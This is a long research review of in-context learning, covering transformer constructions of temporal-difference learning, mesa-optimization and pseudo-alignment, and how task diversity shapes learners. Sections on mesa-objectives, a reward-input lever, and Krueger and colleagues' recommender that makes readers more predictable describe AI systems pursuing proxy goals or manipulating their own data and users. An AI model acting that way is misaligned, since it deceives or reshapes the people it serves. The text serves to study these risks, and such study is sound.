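Xie and colleagues showed that their hand-built weights are a global minimum of a pretraining loss. The loss measures how large the next temporal-difference update would still be after many reasoning steps. It can't go below zero, and with the hand-built weights it approaches zero as the number of steps grows. But the proof covers only transformers with most weights fixed in advance, and it doesn't show that gradient descent reaches this minimum or that no others exist. The loss is also built around temporal-difference learning, so an algorithm that does such learning would naturally do well on it.

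In their experiment, Xie and colleagues let all the weights change and trained on 5,000 randomly drawn versions of Boyan's chain, a small standard test problem, with 16 reasoning steps each. On average over ten runs, the weights that the construction needs grew during training, and the rest stayed small. So training found the algorithm in a one-layer model whose input already separated features, next features and rewards.

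Liang and Lai trained their transformer to copy a teacher. They computed the correct SARSA or actor-critic update and penalized the transformer for deviating from it. They proved that training converges to the right weights at an exponential rate, but only for starting weights close enough to the right ones.

The experimental results were better than the theorem guarantees. The weights that the construction needs started at small random values and the others at zero, and training used 5,000 random worlds with nine states and four actions. The learned weights matched the predicted pattern almost perfectly. In 100 new worlds, the transformer's average reward closely followed the teacher's over many updates. With the same frozen weights, it also found the shortest safe path in a cliff-walking task, whose structure is very different from that of the random worlds.

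All these proofs use linear attention, which leaves the attention scores unchanged. Ordinary transformers first apply softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. When Liang and Lai tried a single softmax attention head, it did worse than the teacher, but a variant with two heads and a different function matched it. Xie and colleagues mention concurrent work that extends the temporal-difference construction to softmax attention, using a modified form of the algorithm.

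The transformer results are the most direct support for the second-learner view, because the weights contain a recognizable learning rule that works in worlds outside the training set and doesn't choose from a list of known tasks. However, Liang and Lai trained the model to copy that rule, and Xie and colleagues used a loss derived from it. Wang and colleagues' 2016 networks were trained only to earn reward, and nobody has shown that their weights contain anything comparable. Networks trained that way may instead learn something closer to a table of counts.

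An in-context learning rule does not give a network a goal in the ordinary sense. In Liang and Lai's system, the transformer reduces errors in its estimates of future reward. The preference for high reward comes from the outside program, which picks the action with the highest estimate. A programmer could change one line of that program to make the agent seek low reward, without changing the transformer.

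### The reward as an input

During training, the algorithm uses the reward to adjust the weights of the 2016 networks. The networks also receive the reward as an input during and after training, and this is the reward's only role once the weights are frozen. Hubinger and colleagues make the general point that a trained system's actions depend on whatever training left inside it, and no longer on the base objective.

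The trained network may steer towards whatever makes the reward input high, or towards something that was correlated with reward in training, such as the color red in the maze example. It may also follow a rule that doesn't steer towards anything, like the bandit player that keeps pulling an arm after a win and switches after a loss.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which is the objective an observer would infer from perfect knowledge of the system's behavior. Every system, even a brick, has a behavioral objective, if only the trivial one of "do whatever this system does". So a bandit agent that behaves as if it were maximizing reward doesn't necessarily represent reward as something to maximize.

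If a network has a mesa-objective, that objective is robustly aligned when it agrees with the base objective both in training and in new settings, and pseudo-aligned when it agrees only on the training data. The agent that seeks red things instead of doors is pseudo-aligned.

The maze example doesn't involve in-context learning, but it is easy to adapt to test what an in-context learner steers towards. Suppose the agent trains in mazes where only the doors are red. It makes several trips in each maze and receives its last reward as an input. The experimenter then puts it in a maze with blue doors and red chairs. Doors give a reward in half of the tests, and chairs do in the other half. The table shows where an agent of each type would end up after a few trips.

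| What the agent has learned | If doors give the reward | If chairs give the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go where the reward input is high | Doors | Chairs |
| Go to doors | Doors | Doors |
| Go to red things | Chairs | Chairs |
| Repeat a fixed route, such as following the left wall | Wherever the route leads | Wherever the route leads |

The experimenter needs both halves of the test. When doors give the reward, an agent that goes to doors behaves the same as one that follows the reward input, and when the red chairs give it, an agent that seeks red behaves the same as the reward follower. The experimenter should also block the agent's usual path. An agent that steers towards an outcome should look for a detour, whereas one with a fixed route should get stuck. Finding a detour doesn't prove that the agent searches, since a large enough set of trained habits could produce the same behaviour,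 but each success with an unfamiliar obstacle would make that explanation less plausible.

The first row of the table is ambiguous in another way. An agent that switches to chairs might be seeking a high reward input, or it might be using the reward as evidence about which object is the target in this maze, as the Bayesian account suggests. Suppose the experimenter adds a lever that sets the reward input to 1 without the agent reaching anything. Pulling it repeatedly would be consistent with both explanations, because an agent that infers its task from rewards could conclude that the lever is the target. In training, the reward given to the network as input always equaled the reward that the algorithm used to score it, so training gave the network no reason to treat the two differently.

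Researchers would have to look inside the network to tell these cases apart. For example, they could try to find activations that represent "the target is red" or "expected reward", change them, and check whether the agent then takes a sensible route to a different place.

There is little evidence on whether these networks pursue reward. Wang and colleagues' bandit networks performed at chance without the reward input, which shows that they used the input but not that they sought reward. The ant that couldn't run backwards is more informative. An agent that pursued reward in any task should at least have begun to turn around when running forwards was no longer rewarded. The ant's failure suggests that reward guided it only among the tasks it had been trained on, though it may simply have lacked the motor skill to go the other way.

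### When an outer loop rewards changing the data

A system can act as if it had long-term aims without having an internal objective. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can improve their results either by doing the task better or by changing the data they receive later. Their example is a news recommender that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its predictions by learning its readers' tastes or by making the readers more predictable.

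Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behavior would improve performance, and "hidden" if it is present but the learner wouldn't learn the behavior even with unlimited training. For example, a recommender that learns only from the current click gets no credit if readers become easier to predict next month. They asked whether changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive without changing the performance measure.

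The first test is a prediction problem with two random targets that both average zero. The best honest forecast is zero for each. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for the second target, the first target will be exactly zero on the next step. If both targets have a variance of 1, honest forecasts give a total squared error that averages 2 per step. Forecasting just over 0.5 for the second target every time adds about 0.25 to the error on that target but removes the error on the first, so the total averages about 1.25.

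The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The table shows the reward in each round.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the training algorithm to optimize only the current reward, so the agent was supposed to defect. By cooperating, it would be giving up reward now to influence its own future situation.

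With ordinary training, the learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner side by side.

1. Let all the copies train for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
2. Score each copy by its performance on the last step.
3. Replace the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights.
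4. Make random changes to the settings, such as the learning rate, and start again.

With large populations, the learners now often failed. In the prisoner's dilemma, a copy that happens to cooperate most of the time benefits from its own earlier moves, so it tends to outscore the defectors, and the outer loop spreads it. Larger populations make such a copy more likely to appear, and shorter intervals give the loop more chances to select it.

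The agents cooperated even with an interval of a single step, which is too short for the outer loop to measure any later consequences. Krueger and colleagues think this happens because a copy that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so cooperators tend to score well. They tested both explanations with other algorithms. An outer loop that maximized total reward over the interval with a standard reinforcement learning method produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with no outer loop at all. It mostly compared defecting after defecting (−0.5) with cooperating after cooperating (0), so defection no longer looked clearly better.

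They also tested a remedy, context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step. The benefit of a cooperative move then goes to the next learner in that copy, so cooperators no longer score higher than the others. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly its level under ordinary training, although with ten learners and an interval of one step the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

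The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, in which readers become more interested in any topic the recommender puts at the top and use the service more often when they like what they see. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, and usually only one type was left after a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more drift only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Krueger and colleagues assumed that recommendations can change readers' interests, so their result is about how training affects the drift, not how real readers behave.

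None of these systems is an in-context learner. The prisoner's dilemma agent consists of one adjustable number, which sets its probability of defecting. It has no memory and can't represent an objective or compare plans. It cooperates with its future self because the outer loop kept the versions that did. So a network's investing in the future is only weak evidence that it has a goal. For the same reason, ruling out mesa-optimizers would not rule out systems that manipulate their own data.

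Training can give an in-context learner the same incentive more directly. Duan and colleagues summed the reward over several episodes, so their network got credit for early moves, such as exploring a maze, that led to more reward later. If the network's actions could also change what it faces later in the trial, the same training would reward changes that increased its later reward, and the incentive wouldn't be hidden.

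The follow-up post *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, on the forum LessWrong, applies the prisoner's dilemma test to language models. A system is "consequence-blind" if it doesn't act on incentives to influence its environment. The post warns that a system that does act on them might seek power or manipulate people. The test is harder to interpret for a language model than for an agent with one adjustable number. The model's training data probably included many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so it might cooperate because the writers recommended it. The post suggests that a carefully designed invented language might help. This would at least make it harder for the model to recognize the game.

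## How much task variety is needed before a model learns in context

A model trained on only a few tasks can store all of them in its weights and use its context only to work out which one it faces. Such a model still improves on those tasks as the context grows, so it counts as an in-context learner on them, but it performs poorly on any other task. In the 2020 thread, Vaniver made the same distinction between locating a known task and learning a new one.

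Both readings of the 2016 results imply that training will produce a learner that can handle new tasks only when memorizing the training tasks is too hard or too slow. In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, the number of different instances also decides the outcome, but the model doesn't specify how many are needed. Since 2022, researchers have tried to find that number by training the same network on different numbers of tasks.

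### Two stored coins

Suppose a trainer uses two coins equally often, one that lands heads with probability 0.2 and one with probability 0.8. A predictor that has memorized them receives ten tosses with 6 heads. Each head is four times as likely from the second coin, each tail is four times as likely from the first, and there are two more heads than tails. The second coin is therefore $4^2=16$ times as probable as the first, and the forecast for the next toss is

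$$\tfrac{16}{17}\times0.8+\tfrac{1}{17}\times0.2=0.765.$$

A general learner, trained on coins of every bias, uses the formula $(h+1)/(n+2)$ from the Bayesian account and forecasts 7/12, or 0.583.

| Tosses so far | Forecast of the two-coin memorizer | Forecast of the general learner |
|---|---|---|
| 6 heads in 10 | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| 60 heads in 100 | 0.800 | 0.598 |
| 8 heads in 10 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
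| 80 heads in 100 | 0.800 | 0.794 |

If the coin's true probability of heads is 0.6, more tosses make the memorizer's predictions worse, because it ends up putting nearly all its weight on the 0.8 coin. Its log-loss is then about 0.10 per toss higher than that of a forecaster who knows the true probability. The general learner's extra loss per toss shrinks towards zero.

If the coin is one of the two from training, the memorizer does better. It settles on 0.8 after a handful of tosses, and its total extra loss never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69. Training scores a network only on the training tasks, so it favors memorizing when the network is able to. Both predictors apply Bayes' rule to the context, but the memorizer's prior covers only two possible coins, while the other predictor's covers a whole range.

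### What the work of 2022 and 2023 found

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. In-context learning appeared when the training sequences were bursty, meaning that a character was rare overall but turned up several times close together, as an unusual surname does in one news story. Having many rare characters also helped. In a bursty sequence, the correct label has often appeared a few items earlier, so the model can use the context to find it. Labels for rare characters are hard to store in the weights, because each character comes up too seldom for small updates to add up.

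In the same year, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, produced thousands of tasks from one dataset of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pixels with a random linear transformation and shuffled which label went with which digit. The transformer received labeled examples in sequence and had to predict each new label.

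When trained on few tasks, the network memorized them and did no better at the end of a sequence than at the start, presumably because a single scrambled image was enough to identify the task. With more tasks, it improved within a sequence, but only on tasks from training. It improved on new scramblings, and even on pictures of clothing, only when trained on at least 8,192 tasks. After 99 examples of clothing, the network, which had been trained on digits, labeled the next picture correctly 62% of the time, compared with 51% for ordinary gradient descent on the same examples. On small color photographs it was right only 19% of the time, and guessing would give 10%.

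Raventós and colleagues (2023) found a similar threshold in linear regression, where each task is a rule that multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers and adds the results. Below the threshold, the transformer predicted as if only the training rules were possible, and above it, as if any rule could occur. They called the second behavior "non-Bayesian" because the best predictor for a finite list of training rules considers only the rules on that list.

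Singh and colleagues (2023) reported that in-context learning can be temporary. In their experiments, the ability appeared and later faded while the training loss kept falling. This was surprising because more training had seemed likely to make an in-context learner better.

These results left open why the thresholds differed so widely between experiments, and why a network would first learn a general solution and then lose it.

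### Four regimes in one small transformer

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own randomly drawn table of transition probabilities. Gibson and colleagues fixed the set of tables before training and varied its size from 8 to 1,024. Each network trained for a million updates on sequences of up to 256 states.

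At nearly every point in training, the network's forecasts were close to those of one of four ideal predictors:

- a general predictor that counts how often each state has appeared so far
- a general predictor that counts what followed the current state on earlier occasions
- a memorizing predictor that uses the frequencies of single states to identify the chain, then looks up its stored table
- a memorizing predictor that identifies the chain from pairs of neighboring states, then looks up its table

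The second predictor uses the coin formula with ten outcomes. If the current state has come up 20 times before and state 7 followed it 5 times, the forecast for state 7 is $(5+1)/(20+10)=0.2$. This formula gives the best possible forecasts on an unfamiliar chain.

Nearly all the networks began by counting single states. What came next depended on the number of chains.

| Training chains | What the network did after the first stage |
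|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorized, first using single states and gradually using pairs |
| About 94 to about 7,000 | Switched abruptly to the general pair-counting method, then drifted into memorizing |
| More than about 7,000 (an estimate) | Switched to the general method and kept it |

Park, Lubana and colleagues had described the four regimes in 2024. Gibson and colleagues reproduced them and explained the boundaries.

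The lower boundary depends on which of two circuits forms faster. The general pair-counting circuit takes about the same number of updates to form however many chains there are, while memorizing takes longer as chains are added. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gains more influence over the output and then receives most of the training signal, so the other stops developing. With 94 chains, 64 runs differed only in their random seeds. The general method appeared early in some runs and had not appeared after 50,000 updates in the others.

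Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast the general circuit grew and how fast the network memorized. Slowing the growth of the general circuit roughly doubled the boundary. Speeding up memorization, by telling the network which chain it was reading, raised the boundary tenfold. The chains were as varied as before in both cases, so the number of tasks needed depends on how training proceeds as well as on the data. This may help explain why the digit experiment needed thousands of tasks and this one fewer than a hundred.

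The upper boundary seems to come from limited capacity. With more chains, the general method lasted longer before memorizing took over, and a curve fitted to these times goes to infinity near 7,000 chains. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains that each network had memorized, gives about 5,000. No finite training run can confirm either estimate, because a network that still generalizes after a million updates might stop later.

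In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, the limit depended mostly on the size of the internal summary that identifies the chain and on the part of the network that turns this summary into a forecast. Removing one hidden layer from that part cut the limit to about a tenth.

### Two circuits for two kinds of learner

The same experiment provides some of the internal evidence that is missing for the 2016 bandit networks. In the memorizing networks, the second attention layer averages over the whole sequence to produce one list of numbers, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector. When they inserted the vector from a chain B sequence while the network was reading chain A, the network made its forecasts from B's transition table. This directly demonstrates that the network infers which known task it is in and uses that inference to make its forecasts.

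In the general networks, by contrast, the first attention layer adds to each state a record of the state before it. The second layer finds the earlier places where the current state occurred and averages the states that followed. Researchers call this arrangement an induction head. It doesn't rely on a stored list of chains, so it can estimate the transition probabilities of a new one.

Neither the induction head nor the task vector compares options against a goal. The induction head fits the phrase "a second learning procedure" much better than the task vector does, even though its output also matches the Bayesian prediction when any chain is possible. The same architecture can therefore fit either reading of in-context learning, depending on the number of tasks or how far training has progressed.

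The match between circuit and behavior isn't strict. The stripped-down model cannot form an induction head, but its task vector also supported general prediction when there were enough chains and the vector was large enough to hold a full transition table.

With 128 training chains, the memorizing method came close to its best performance on those chains after about 100 states of context, while the general pair-counting method needed around 10,000 to do comparably well. A system with short contexts therefore has more to gain from memorizing.

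### Fit against complexity

If memorizing gives a better score on the training tasks, it is strange that training would ever produce the general method first. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a rational compromise between fitting the data and keeping the solution simple. They treat a network's forecast as a weighted mixture of the memorizing and the general predictor, and derive how the weights change during training. The logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing is

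$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training updates, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizer's loss is on the training tasks. $\Delta K$ is a penalty for the memorizer's greater complexity. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe how quickly evidence accumulates during training, and a third constant, inside $\Delta K$, sets how strongly the network favors simple solutions.

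Wurgaft and colleagues measured each predictor's complexity by compressing its program together with the data it needs and taking the size of the smallest resulting file. A memorizer's file includes its list of tasks, so it grows with every task added, while the general predictor's file stays the same size.

Early in training, $N$ is small, the penalty dominates and the network behaves like the general predictor. The first term grows with every update, and once it exceeds the penalty, the network behaves more like the memorizer. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time of the change:

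$$N^*=\left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the ratio of $\Delta K$ to $\Delta L$ would make the general method last four times as long. Adding tasks raises $\Delta K$ because the stored list gets longer, and it lowers $\Delta L$ because a memorizer with a long enough list makes nearly the same forecasts as the general predictor. As this predicts, Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time before the general method faded grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

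They tested the formula in three settings: drawing colored balls from urns (the coin example with more outcomes), linear regression, and classification with two labels. With only three adjustable constants per setting, the formula closely predicted the trained transformers' outputs, including in conditions not used to fit those constants. In linear regression, it accounted for 97% of the variation on average. Wider networks memorized more, as one would expect if extra capacity reduces the penalty on complexity.

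The size of a compressed file roughly measures how hard a solution is for a transformer to implement, and Wurgaft and colleagues call this roughness a crucial limitation. In addition, two predictors explain nearly all of the networks' behavior in the three settings. The formula's success therefore shows that the compromise describes these networks well, but a language model may have many more strategies available.

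On this account, a diversity threshold is the level of task diversity above which fading takes longer than the training run, so reports of a fixed threshold partly reflect when training stopped. Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers drift slowly towards memorizing even with many tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues had reported that in that case further training only moves them closer to the general solution. Wurgaft and colleagues also reject the label "non-Bayesian" for the general solution, because it is Bayes-optimal for the wider set of possible tasks and can be the rational choice for a learner that prefers simplicity.

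The two accounts differ on whether fading ever stops. In the formula, the general method lasts forever only if memorizing brings no gain, while Gibson and colleagues propose that the network cannot store the tasks once their number passes a finite threshold. In both accounts, more tasks delay fading and a more capable network can memorize more. Gautam Reddy co-authored both papers, so their agreement is not fully independent.

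### Rare tasks in the training mix

Task variety depends on how the tasks are distributed as well as how many there are. Two trainers could each use 5,000 regression rules, one drawing nearly all of them from a narrow range and the other including some extreme ones. The second distribution has heavier tails, meaning that extreme rules are more common.

Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, proved that heavier tails have opposite effects on two kinds of error. The first is the error in identifying an unfamiliar task from its context. After $T$ examples, the main part of their upper limit on this error is proportional to

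$$\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)},$$

where $\pi(\theta^*)$ is the density that training gave to the true task. The limit resembles the one for a list of separate tasks, where a rarer task costs the predictor more.

When each task is a single number drawn from a normal distribution, a task six standard deviations from the mean has $\log 1/\pi(\theta^*)=18.9$. Under a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the value is 7.7. At 1.5 standard deviations, the normal distribution gives the lower value, 2.0 compared with 2.8. Heavy tails therefore help with extreme tasks but can hurt on fairly ordinary ones.

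The second kind of error comes from training on a limited sample of tasks. Azizian and Hasan's upper bound on this error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, but it increases with heavier tails, because a small sample will include a few extreme tasks that represent their region badly. The bound also implies that the number of tasks should be much larger than the number of examples in the context.

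Azizian and Hasan then trained transformers on regression rules drawn from distributions with different tails and tested them on rules with a shifted average. With an unlimited supply of training rules, the lightest tails gave the lowest error for small shifts and the heaviest gave the lowest error for large ones. With few training rules, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared. This fits earlier work by Chan, Singh and their colleagues, which Azizian and Hasan summarize as showing that heavier tails improve in-context learning only up to a point.

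Having too few training tasks does more harm when the values within each task depend strongly on earlier ones. In another experiment, each task was a random process with a long memory, so old values continued to affect new ones. When Azizian and Hasan cut the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500, the error on unshifted test tasks tripled for the processes with the strongest dependence but barely changed for those with the weakest. Extra examples from a strongly dependent sequence repeat much of the information in earlier ones, so they can't replace new tasks.

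All of these were numerical tasks with a known distribution. Azizian and Hasan suggest that the same compromise applies to text, but nobody can write down the distribution of tasks in a body of text to test this.

### What the training tasks have in common

In this literature, "task diversity" can mean the number of tasks of one kind, as in the experiments with coins and chains, or the number of different kinds of task. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, modeled diversity in the second sense, with each kind of task varying in only a few directions.

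Suppose a regression rule has four inputs. One family of training tasks uses only the first input, with varying strength, and another uses only the second. No training task uses both. Kwon and colleagues proved that the best single-layer transformer with linear attention still handles every mixture of the first two inputs, given a long enough context. The two-coin memorizer, by contrast, could never infer a bias between those of its two coins. The transformer can handle mixtures because a single linear attention layer can represent which directions occur in training and how strongly, but not that they never occur together.

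Inputs three and four are a different matter. If the test rules point at an angle $\theta$ away from the $q$ directions in training, the error with a long context approaches

$$q\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is unavoidable noise. With $q=2$ and no noise, the error is 0.5 at 30 degrees. At 90 degrees it is 2, which is no better than always guessing zero. More examples don't help, because the trained layer ignores the directions in which the new rules vary.

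Kwon and colleagues saw the same pattern in a six-layer GPT-2 model, which uses ordinary rather than linear attention. They suggest that some reported successes on unfamiliar tasks involved test tasks within the range of directions covered in training. They also call the failure outside that range a fundamental limitation of in-context learning. Results from two architectures trained on chosen kinds of function don't support so general a claim, but they are a good reason to ask which directions a "new" test task shares with the training tasks.

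Shared structure also makes the learner form sooner. In many of these experiments, the training loss stays almost flat for a long time before it falls steeply. If two families share some directions, the network trains on those twice as often, learns them first and then learns the rest quickly. In the theory, this shortens the main flat period by at most about 17%, compared with one family that covers the same directions evenly. Families that share no directions do not shorten it. The derivation assumes a relation between the speeds of the two stages, though simulations matched it well.

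More tasks of the same kind can have the opposite effect. Kirsch and colleagues found that the flat period got longer as they added digit tasks, lasting about 35,000 updates in one run.

### What an engineer could measure

The first quantity to check is the number of distinct tasks, which can be far smaller than the number of examples. In the chain experiment, the model trained on 128 million sequences (a million updates of 128 sequences each) drawn from at most 1,024 chains. An engineer should also check how different the tasks are. If each task can be summarized by a few fitted numbers, such as regression coefficients, the engineer can count the independent directions in which those numbers vary and see whether a few extreme tasks dominate the sample.

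The second quantity is repetition, the total number of training sequences divided by the number of tasks. With 8 chains, each chain supplied 16 million sequences, and with 1,024 chains, each supplied 125,000. Heavy repetition gives a network time to memorize, but some repetition can help. When Kirsch and colleagues used the same label shuffling for a fixed share of every batch, the flat period vanished. The network first memorized the repeated case and then learned the general method. Engineers should count repetition within a context separately, because burstiness there encourages a network to use the context.

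The effect of training time shows up only if the engineer saves copies of the network throughout training and tests each copy in three ways:

1. On new data from the training tasks.
2. On tasks of the same kind that the engineer kept out of training.
3. On tasks that differ from the training tasks in a known way, such as rules with larger coefficients.

For each test, the engineer should plot performance against context length. If only the first curve rises, that indicates the network is identifying stored tasks. If the first two rise, that indicates a general learner, at least for that kind of task. If the second curve gets worse from one saved copy to the next while the first gets better, memorization is replacing in-context learning, and an earlier copy may be better to use. The training loss doesn't show this change, because it improves throughout.

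Near a threshold, one run isn't enough to tell which kind of learner will result from training. The 64 runs on 94 chains had the same architecture and the same distribution of chains but produced different kinds of learner.

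## Whether a deployed service's data supply the same conditions

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers chose the tasks because they wanted a network that adapts. A company that builds a payment filter only wants good decisions about payments, and that aim does not require the filter to keep learning after its release. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) bases a general picture of advanced AI on this separation between performing a task and learning new ones. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services that perform tasks for clients, including developing new services. No single system would have to be a general learner with goals of its own.

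### Drexler's case

Drexler distinguishes learning from competence. We call a child intelligent for how well it learns, and an expert for what she can already do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming long-term memories, she could still solve hard problems. Learning and competence normally occur together in people, but software developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a version of it that Drexler describes as "a fixed, stable software object".

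He also thinks that learning works better centrally than in each individual system. He uses the example of self-driving cars, and thinks a car that learned only from its own trips couldn't compete with cars that share their experience. A thousand cars sending their experience to one place gather it a thousand times faster than a single car could, and the developer can then train one model on all of it and test that model before any car receives it.

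Drexler also argues that services have bounded tasks. Optimizing a system heavily for one task usually makes it worse at others. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, and an efficient translation program will never plan a vehicle's route. Skills outside the task use computing power, so training that penalizes computation will remove them. If the objective is also limited in time and scope, stronger optimization leaves less room for behavior nobody asked for.

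Drexler's argument that learning and competence are separate does not fully account for in-context learners. He writes that trained reinforcement learning agents act "without receiving reward", but the bandit networks of 2016 still needed reward as an input after training. The separation therefore holds only if the developer controls the memory as well as the weights. Drexler does say that digital systems make this possible, because their memory is a distinct component. A developer could, for example, wipe the memory after every task. That suits a translation service, where each document is a separate job, but a payment filter would lose useful evidence about recent fraud.

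The argument from bounded tasks has a similar limit. Cost pressure removes skills that a task doesn't need, such as route planning, but it would leave a fraud filter's ability to work out what fraudsters are doing right now, because that is part of its task.

Drexler himself warned in 2019 that services working together might develop unintended agent-like behavior, and he called for more study of how to avoid it. In 2023 he wrote that he had imagined specialized systems for specialized services, whereas a single language model could now translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He thought his framework still fit, because developers adapt the general model to focused roles through extra training and prompts that set its context. But he conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed.

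A prompt can turn a general model into a translator only because the model responds to its context. A service built this way therefore starts with some ability to learn in context, whatever its own data look like.

### Narrow tasks that keep changing

The budget argument for using narrow training tasks as a precaution against mesa-optimizers is a separate reason to prefer services. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that many narrow services could together offer everything a single general system would, perhaps without losing competitiveness, but they offer no experiment to support this.

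A service with a narrow job can still face a great variety of cases. A fraud filter has one task, but the pattern that separates fraud from ordinary spending can differ by country and by month. Restricting a service to payments fixes the high-level features but leaves the details free to vary, so $N$, the count of different instances, is vague in practice.

They also suspect that training a model to predict people makes mesa-optimizers more likely. People often pursue goals, so the model may need to reason about optimization, and it could reuse that ability in its own decisions. Restricting a service to one job wouldn't prevent this if the job is to predict what a shopper wants or what a thief will try next. However, this argument is about models that search, and a model could learn from its context without searching.

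### A single stream as many tasks

In the training loop of Wang and colleagues, someone draws a new task and resets the network's activations before each episode. A deployed service receives one continuous stream, so a defender of services might still say that it lacks the designer meta-training needs. Ortega and colleagues argue that this difference need not matter, because a model with finite memory can itself divide the stream into episodes.

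In their setup, the data source has a hidden state $z_t$, which changes by a fixed rule and determines the symbol $x_t$ that the model receives. Each symbol moves the model's memory state $m_t$ to the next one, $m_{t+1}=f(x_t,m_t)$. Both the source and the model have finitely many states.

1. The stream never ends and the memory has finitely many states, so at least one memory state, $m^*$, comes up infinitely often.
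2. Cut the stream at every return to $m^*$.
3. At each cut the model is in exactly the same condition, as if someone had reset it.
4. The source may be in a different state at each cut, and its state there determines all the symbols until the next cut. It plays the part of the task $\theta$ in meta-training.
5. An algorithm that updates the model on a long enough stretch of the past therefore trains it on many segments with different tasks.

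The table follows their example.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol received | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_5$ | $x_6$ | $x_7$ | $x_8$ | $x_9$ | $x_{10}$ |
| Memory state | $m_1$ | $m^*$ | $m_3$ | $m^*$ | $m_5$ | $m_6$ | $m^*$ | $m_8$ | $m_9$ | $m^*$ |
| Source state | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | $z_4$ | $z_5$ | $z_6$ | $z_7$ | $z_8$ | $z_9$ | $z_{10}$ |
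| Segment | none | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Task of the segment | none | $z_2$ | $z_2$ | $z_4$ | $z_4$ | $z_4$ | $z_7$ | $z_7$ | $z_7$ | $z_{10}$ |

(In their text, Ortega and colleagues start the second segment one symbol later. The version here is the one that fits their equations.)

A spam filter that remembers only whether each of the last two messages was spam has four memory states, and "neither was spam" will come up often. One time the filter returns to that state, the mailbox may be in a quiet week; another time, a spam campaign may be about to begin. The filter can't tell these cases apart at the cut. Once the next message is spam, though, the memory changes, and weights that respond to the change will predict the following messages better. Training on the stream favors those weights even though no one has defined a task.

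### What the single-stream argument leaves open

The argument doesn't establish what the model learns, because it applies to any stream, including one whose source never changes state. The memory returns to $m^*$ there too, but every segment has the same task, so the model has nothing to adapt to. The number of different tasks can't exceed the number of states in the source. If there are few tasks, the model may store them all, as happened in the experiments on task diversity. Ortega and colleagues say that we cannot easily control what a model learns in this way, and that it could acquire undesirable properties.

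The argument also does not establish how well the model learns. Meta-training draws tasks independently, but here the source starts each segment in the state it had at the end of the previous one, so neighboring tasks may be nearly identical. The earlier doubts about whether training reaches the best solution also apply.

The argument gives no useful estimate of how soon any of this happens. If a network's memory consists of 48 numbers stored in 32 bits each, it has $2^{1536}$ possible states, so an exact return might never occur in practice. Ortega and colleagues mention that more advanced mathematics can relax the assumption of finitely many states, so near-returns would presumably be enough, but they don't work this out. Each training update also changes $f$, so the memory may stop passing through $m^*$ altogether.

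The argument still holds against the objection that only a designer can set up meta-training. Whether a particular service ends up with an in-context learner depends on its data and how its owner trains the model.

### Four conditions to check

The single-stream argument and the earlier experiments suggest four conditions under which training would favor an in-context learner in a service.

- Outcomes reach the context. The model's input shows how earlier cases turned out, and this information arrives while the rule behind it still holds.
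- Memory spans a change. The context holds enough recent cases to reveal that the rule is no longer the old one.
- Training windows span a change. The training sequences cover several rules, and each is long enough for the algorithm to connect an early case with a later prediction.
- The rule changes faster than the owner refits the weights. Otherwise the weights can follow the rule by themselves.

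The training window is the easiest condition to overlook, because a service can have a memory and still get little training in how to use it. Ordinary training on stored sequences works backwards through the data, so it can calculate, for example, how a number placed in memory at step 10 affected an error at step 60. *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) explains why this is harder for a model that learns from each event as it arrives, without storing past events. An exact online method has existed since 1989, but it must track how each memory value depends on every weight. With 48 memory values and 10,000 weights, it must update 480,000 numbers at each step. The paper proposes a recurrent unit designed for streams, so this obstacle may not last.

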